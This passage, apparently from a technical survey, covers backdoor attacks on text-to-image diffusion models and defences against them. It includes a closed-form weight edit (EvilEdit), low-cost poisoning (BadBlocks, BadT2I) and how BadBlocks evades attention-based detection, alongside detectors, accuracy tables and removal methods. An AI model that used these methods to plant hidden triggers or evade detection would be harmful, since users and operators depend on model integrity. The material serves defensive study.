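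EvilEdit changes the cross-attention layers instead, and needs neither training nor data. These layers multiply the embedding e of each word by matrices to obtain the keys and values that the picture draws on. To make a trigger such as "beautiful dog" behave like "zebra", an attacker can change a matrix W to W′ so that W′e_trigger equals We_target. The smallest change that does this is

$$W'=W+\frac{(We_{\text{target}}-We_{\text{trigger}})\,e_{\text{trigger}}^{\top}}{\|e_{\text{trigger}}\|^2}$$

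Embeddings at right angles to the trigger's give the same result as before, so most unrelated prompts should change little.

Other attacks fine-tune the model on poisoned pairs. BadT2I uses captions that contain the trigger, and a version of DreamBooth uses pictures of the wrong subject to teach the model a new word. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Stable Diffusion 1.4, BadT2I succeeded in 100% of tests, the DreamBooth attack in 92.9% and EvilEdit in 46.8%.

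An attacker can implant a backdoor by fine-tuning only a small part of the network. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains about 18 million of Stable Diffusion's 1,066 million parameters, all in the upsampling part of the denoiser. The attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on three models. FID for clean prompts rose from 17.98 to 18.78 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell slightly on the other two models. One pass over 20,000 samples took 1.4 hours on an Nvidia A40 GPU, compared with 9.5 hours for VillanDiffusion.

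### Searching for a trigger without labels

Planting a backdoor in a generator works much as it does in BadNets, but finding the trigger is harder. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label in turn, whereas a generator's backdoor could target any picture. A defender who doesn't know the target can't specify what the search should look for.

Noise triggers leave another clue. When the starting noise contains BadDiffusion's trigger, the denoiser's first estimate should contain about half of it, so a defender can use gradients to look for a pattern that reappears in this way. Elijah, the first defence for backdoored diffusion models, relies on the shift in the noise and then retrains the model to remove it. TERD, as Wu and colleagues describe it, covers all these attacks with one formula:

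$$x_t=a(x_0,t)\,x_0+b(t)\,n+c(t)\,r$$

It recovers r and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the triggered noise and ordinary noise. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared length of the shift. The divergence is zero without a trigger and about 74 for the 14 by 14 square above, so a correctly recovered trigger is easy to recognise.

Neither method works on prompt triggers, because they don't shift the starting noise. Trying every phrase isn't practical either. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces gives more than 10¹⁴ possible three-piece triggers, and someone would have to decide whether the picture was wrong for each one.

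Even a noise or image trigger may escape detection if it changes with the input. Qin and colleagues use a backdoor to protect a model against theft, training it to work only on pictures that carry a hidden signature. They show that a thief who has the model and some correct input-output pairs can recover a fixed signature by gradient search, so they train a second network to give each picture its own signature. A signature recovered for one picture then doesn't work on others. An attacker could hide a trigger in the same way.

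Adversarial neuron pruning, another defence borrowed from classifiers, also proved unreliable. It disturbs a network's weights on the theory that a backdoored classifier will then collapse to the attacker's label. Chou and colleagues tried using it to make a diffusion model reveal its target picture, but the result depended heavily on the settings. At a poison rate of 5%, the lowest reconstruction error over five rounds was 0.030, but with twice the learning rate the error rose from 0.114 to 0.163.

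Clipping the estimate of the clean picture to the valid range of pixel values during sampling is a much simpler defence against BadDiffusion, and it worked better. At a poison rate of 20%, it lowered the SSIM with the target hat from 1.00 to 0.28 and left FID at 8.9. Chou and colleagues found this defence by accident and warn that a more advanced attack may get around it.

### Watching for a trigger in use

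If a defender can't find the trigger in advance, the remaining option is to notice when someone uses it. T2IShield examines attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the picture draws on each word. A trigger that dominates the picture makes the maps of all the words look alike. For a prompt of L words with maps M₁ to M_L and an average map M̄, the test computes

$$F=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|M_i-\bar M\big\|_F$$

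where the norm is the square root of the summed squared differences. A value below a threshold suggests a trigger.

BadBlocks exploits the way T2IShield averages attention maps over all the denoiser's blocks. If one block in ten behaves abnormally, averaging shrinks the abnormality to a tenth of its size. Wu and colleagues report that BadBlocks evades attention-based detection for this reason.

Wang and colleagues look at the noise estimates instead. In ordinary sampling, the estimate changes smoothly from one step to the next, but a trigger can make it jump as the picture turns towards the attacker's target. Their detector computes the average squared difference between neighbouring estimates n̂_t and n̂_{t−1}, and raises an alarm if at any checked step

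$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat n_t,\hat n_{t-1}\big)>\mu_t+k_t\,\sigma_t$$

Here μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation for 500 clean prompts. At a step where μ_t is 0.010, σ_t is 0.002 and k_t is 2.5, the limit is 0.015. The factor k_t ranges from 2.5 to 6 and is larger where clean estimates vary little, because checking many steps against a tight limit would cause false alarms.

The table compares how often each detector correctly classified prompts as clean or triggered. UFID checks whether images generated repeatedly for a prompt are suspiciously similar, and NaviT2I looks for unusual neuron activity in the first sampling step.

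| Detector | BadT2I, one token | BadT2I, several tokens | EvilEdit | VillanDiffusion | DreamBooth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, threshold test | 51.6% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 63.7% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| T2IShield, second test | 50.9% | 51.1% | 49.1% | 72.4% | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| UFID | 50.9% | 58.9% | 54.2% | 91.9% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| NaviT2I | 91.4% | 74.5% | 63.4% | 93.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
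| Backdoor Sentinel | 93.8% | 91.2% | 74.4% | 96.2% | 74.9% | 86.1% |

VillanDiffusion is the easiest to detect because its triggered pictures all look alike. BadT2I and EvilEdit often change only part of the picture, so the rest still varies normally, and T2IShield did little better than guessing at detecting them. NaviT2I misses the DreamBooth backdoor because that attack disturbs the denoiser mainly in the middle and later steps. Backdoor Sentinel checks more of the denoising process, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of the prompts for EvilEdit and DreamBooth.

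The detector's own developers produced these results, and the five attacks don't include BadBlocks. An average accuracy of 86.1% is also less useful when triggers are rare. If errors are equally common for clean and triggered prompts, and one prompt in a thousand contains a trigger, the detector raises about 160 false alarms for every trigger it catches. A tougher test would use an attacker who knows about the detector and trains the backdoor to keep the noise estimates smooth.

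Wei and colleagues divide methods for removing backdoors into general ones, such as further fine-tuning, and ones that first recover the trigger. Wang and colleagues remove backdoors without recovering the trigger. They take a prompt flagged as suspicious and have a language model write 100 longer versions that keep its original words. Another generator then produces normal images for these prompts. Fine-tuning teaches the denoiser to follow those images, but only at the steps where the backdoor acts.

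The new method cut the average success rate of four attacks from 84.9% to 1.5%. UCE, which erases the trigger as if it were an unwanted concept, cut it only to 23.2% and more than doubled the FID for clean prompts, from 42.9 to 90.2. The new method's average FID was almost unchanged at 42.4, but only because a large fall for DreamBooth offset rises of 4 to 8 points for the other three attacks. The repair can't begin until a triggered prompt has been detected, so it can't remove a backdoor that nobody has used yet.
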